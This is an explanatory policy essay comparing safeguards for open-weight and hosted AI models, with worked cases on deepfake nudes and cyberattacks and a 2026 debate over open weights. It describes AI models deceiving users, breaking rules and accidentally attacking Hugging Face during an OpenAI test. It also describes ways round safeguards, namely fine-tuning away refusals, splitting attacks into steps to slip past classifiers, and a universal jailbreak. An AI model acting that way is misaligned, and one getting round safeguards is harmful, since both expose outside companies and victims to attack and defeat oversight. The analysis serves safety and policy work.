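| Data filter | Illegal or personal material in the dataset; toxic output; dangerous knowledge | Ordinary users without the missing material; some hobbyists | Anyone who has the material: under $100 of computing in tests on small models, or nothing if a prompt is enough | Only in a new version | Weaker knowledge of neighbouring subjects; lost text by or about minorities |
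| Shipped output filter | Sexual or offensive output; accidental misuse | Ordinary users of apps that keep it on | Anyone who runs the model, for free | Only for people who install the update | Blocked harmless output |
| Licence | Any use it forbids | Mainly organisations that check licences | Anyone willing to ignore it, at a small legal risk | Rarely, for copies already released | Bans on some beneficial uses; legal review |
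| Download gate | Misuse by people whom the publisher refuses | Ordinary users, until somebody reposts the files | Any approved person, for free | Only for new downloads | Delay, disclosure of identity, unexplained refusals |
| Refusal training | Harmful requests of many kinds | Most ordinary users | A hobbyist for small models; $1,200 to $4,400 for GLM-5.3; free for anyone who finds a modified copy | Only in new weights that users adopt | Refusals of harmless requests |
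| Hosted controls | Misuse through the service | Most ordinary users and hobbyists; some attackers | Nobody outside can remove them, but a skilled user may find a way past | Yes, for everyone at once | Loss of privacy, refused security work, sudden loss of the model |

Hosted controls work best against misuse of a particular model, but they do nothing for people whose photographs or passwords are in the training data, or for the victims in abuse images that a company has downloaded. Only filtering the data helps these people, and a company that keeps its dataset secret has the same duty as LAION to filter it.

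Filtering and monitoring also burden different people. A filter that removes virology data mainly affects biologists, while monitoring affects every customer, including those who never ask for anything dangerous. Someone with confidential records may prefer a weaker open model to a better one whose owner can read the prompts.

### Request one: a sexual image of a real person

Suppose a man has a photograph of a colleague and wants software to make her appear naked. Filtering sexual images out of the training data offers little protection, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still produce nudity even after such filtering. Removing pictures of the colleague would not help, because he supplies one himself.

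An output filter shipped with the model is better suited to this request, since Stable Diffusion's checker covers nudity. The filter would stop him in an app that keeps it on, but not on his own computer, where he can turn it off. The licence forbids harassment, which gives the developer grounds to complain if it ever learns of the picture. A download gate would not stop him, since it would only ask for his name and email address.

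Whether refusal training is an option depends on the type of model. A simple image generator turns text straight into a picture and has no conversation in which to decline. Developers can train instruction-following image editors to refuse some requests, but the AI Forensics test suggests that most have not done so effectively.

A hosted service can choose to check the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished image, and then ban the account, but very few of the popular Spaces on Hugging Face checked anything. A user blocked by such checks can turn to an open model. Casper explains in his talk that offenders who make abuse images of children prefer open models because they work offline, where there is little chance of moderation. People who misuse photographs in other ways have the same reason to use them. Because the images take so little skill to make, technical safeguards mostly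 stop people who would give up at the first obstacle. Stopping the others depends on taking down the tools and prosecuting those who use them.

### Request two: help with a cyberattack

As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a data filter would offer little protection against a criminal who wants to use a model to break into a company's network, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. According to Axios, Z.AI did the opposite of filtering by having GLM-5.3 practise security tasks so that it would get better at finding vulnerabilities.

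The licence and the shipped filter would not delay someone already planning to break the law. Z.AI's early-access programme would have kept them out for two weeks. If they asked GLM-5.3 plainly for an attack, its refusal training would probably stop them, but they could download a modified copy. They would not need much skill after that. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours to turn a known Chrome bug into a working exploit chain, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Vonk puts the cost of such a run at $20.40.

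On a hosted model, the classifiers would catch an explicit request for an attack. A careful criminal would ask for one step at a time, and many of the steps look like ordinary security work, so the company has to monitor the whole sequence of requests. It may still miss the attack, as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak suggests.

These checks also block defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing accidentally attacked Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that hosted models failed to help with the defence, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused when the letter writer's team asked them for a security scan of a program. Vetting customers, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, solves this problem for defenders who are approved.

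A hosted service's controls therefore keep a hacking ability from criminals only until an open model catches up, which AISI estimates takes just months. That delay is valuable mainly if defenders use it to find and repair flaws.

### Misuse and misalignment

In both examples, a person uses the model as a tool to cause harm. In misalignment, the model itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, for example by deceiving them or breaking rules to finish a task. A licence addresses only people. Filtering out hazardous knowledge limits what a misaligned model could do, but a model that knows no virology can still falsely claim that its code works.

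The attack on Hugging Face shows why the difference matters. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, calls it the most instructive event in the field and notes that it did not involve open weights. OpenAI was running the models on an internal test of hacking ability. No customer had asked for an attack, so there was no account to ban. A secure test environment would have helped, or models that recognised that they should not attack an outside company.

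Filtering can affect a model's own conduct if it targets text about AI systems rather than dangerous subjects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, then gave them scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose the misaligned action more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding such documents helped more than removing the bad examples. Later safety training shrank the differences between the models but did not eliminate them.

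The result suggests that a publisher of an open corpus can influence the aims of models that others train on it. But picking the right answer in a short scenario is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools, and larger models may learn differently.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is fair regarding the likelihood of misalignment, since publishing a model's weights does not change the model. But open release makes a misaligned model harder to fix, because no publisher can recall downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues also warn that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to the products built on it.

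Open weights also help researchers find such flaws. Some alignment research, and much of the research on how models represent ideas internally, requires direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

### Why developers combine safeguards

Since every safeguard fails against somebody, developers use several. If check *i* misses a share *m*ᵢ of harmful requests and the checks fail independently, the share that gets past all *n* of them is

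*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

Suppose a hosted service has an input classifier, a model with refusal training and an output classifier, and each independently misses 10% of harmful requests. Together they would miss only 0.1%. Someone who downloads the same model can leave out both classifiers, so only the refusal training remains. If they also modify the weights as Anthropic modified GLM-5.3, the model fails to refuse 88% to 98% of the time, and that becomes the miss rate for the whole system.

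Even for a hosted model, multiplying the failure rates of the checks underestimates the overall failure rate, because checks often fail together. The universal jailbreak got past all of OpenAI's safeguards with one technique. Layers add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. For example, a prompt that gets past an output classifier does not supply the facts that a data filter removed from the model's training data.

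For open releases, Casper and colleagues focus on measures that a user cannot simply switch off. They want developers to curate the training data, train models to resist tampering, test modified versions as well as the original, release in stages, and trace where copies go. They count 16 unsolved technical problems in these areas, so this work is still largely research. They do not argue against open weights, but they want developers to publish their safety methods and test results along with the weights so that others can improve on them.

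Tse and colleagues apply the same idea to release decisions. A developer should publish the full weights only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the model's safeguards. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should release in stages or restrict access, and if the model crosses a red line, suspend the release. The judgement depends on where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after the worst modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model may therefore become acceptable to release once hospitals and utilities have repaired their software.

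Under the framework, open models should have lower thresholds than hosted ones, because a hosted service's controls reduce some of the risk. The framework does not assign GLM-5.3 to a category, although it presents the staged release as a good example. By the framework's standard, Z.AI had to judge the model without its refusals, and the final safety work during the two-week delay could do little to change that judgement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes release tiers based on demonstrated safety, after finding that developers' practices vary widely and follow no common standard.

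### The 2026 debate on open weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, companies published an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and systems in the US military. Tech Policy Press counts 35 signatories, including Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

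Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Anthropic argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

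Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about who benefits from wide access. The signatories hold that open models make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

Critics suspect commercial motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. The Next Web notes that when the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other models already had the same ability, much as the letter's signatories argued in July. Mishcon de Reya finds it odd that an industry facing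 lawsuits over its own training data complains about distillation. It adds that wanting powerful AI in American rather than Chinese hands may be good policy but "is not a safety argument".

The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, since Amodei opposed the restriction in June and the proposed ban in July. The worry about competition is harder to answer. Even a mandatory test that applied equally to everyone would be much harder for open models to pass, because an honest tester has to assume that users will remove the safeguards. That risk may justify testing open models more strictly, but stricter tests would also benefit companies that sell hosted models, including Anthropic. Having an independent body run the tests using published criteria could ease this worry.

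There is a case for openness even if its supporters lose the argument about attackers. Tse and colleagues list benefits that a hosted service can't fully match: people can keep sensitive data on their own premises, work without an internet connection, adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and check a developer's claims. Open weights also spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries. Some researchers want to go further. James Landay of Stanford argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that science and society need truly open-source models. With weights alone, outsiders cannot search the training data for abuse images or personal records, as they did with LAION-5B and CommonPool.

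Whether open models help attackers more than defenders may depend on the field. A software company can use an open model to find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to customers within days. Hugging Face has already used an open model to defend itself. There is no comparable fix for a population without a vaccine, so developers have a much stronger reason to withhold a model that can help create a virus than one that can find software bugs.
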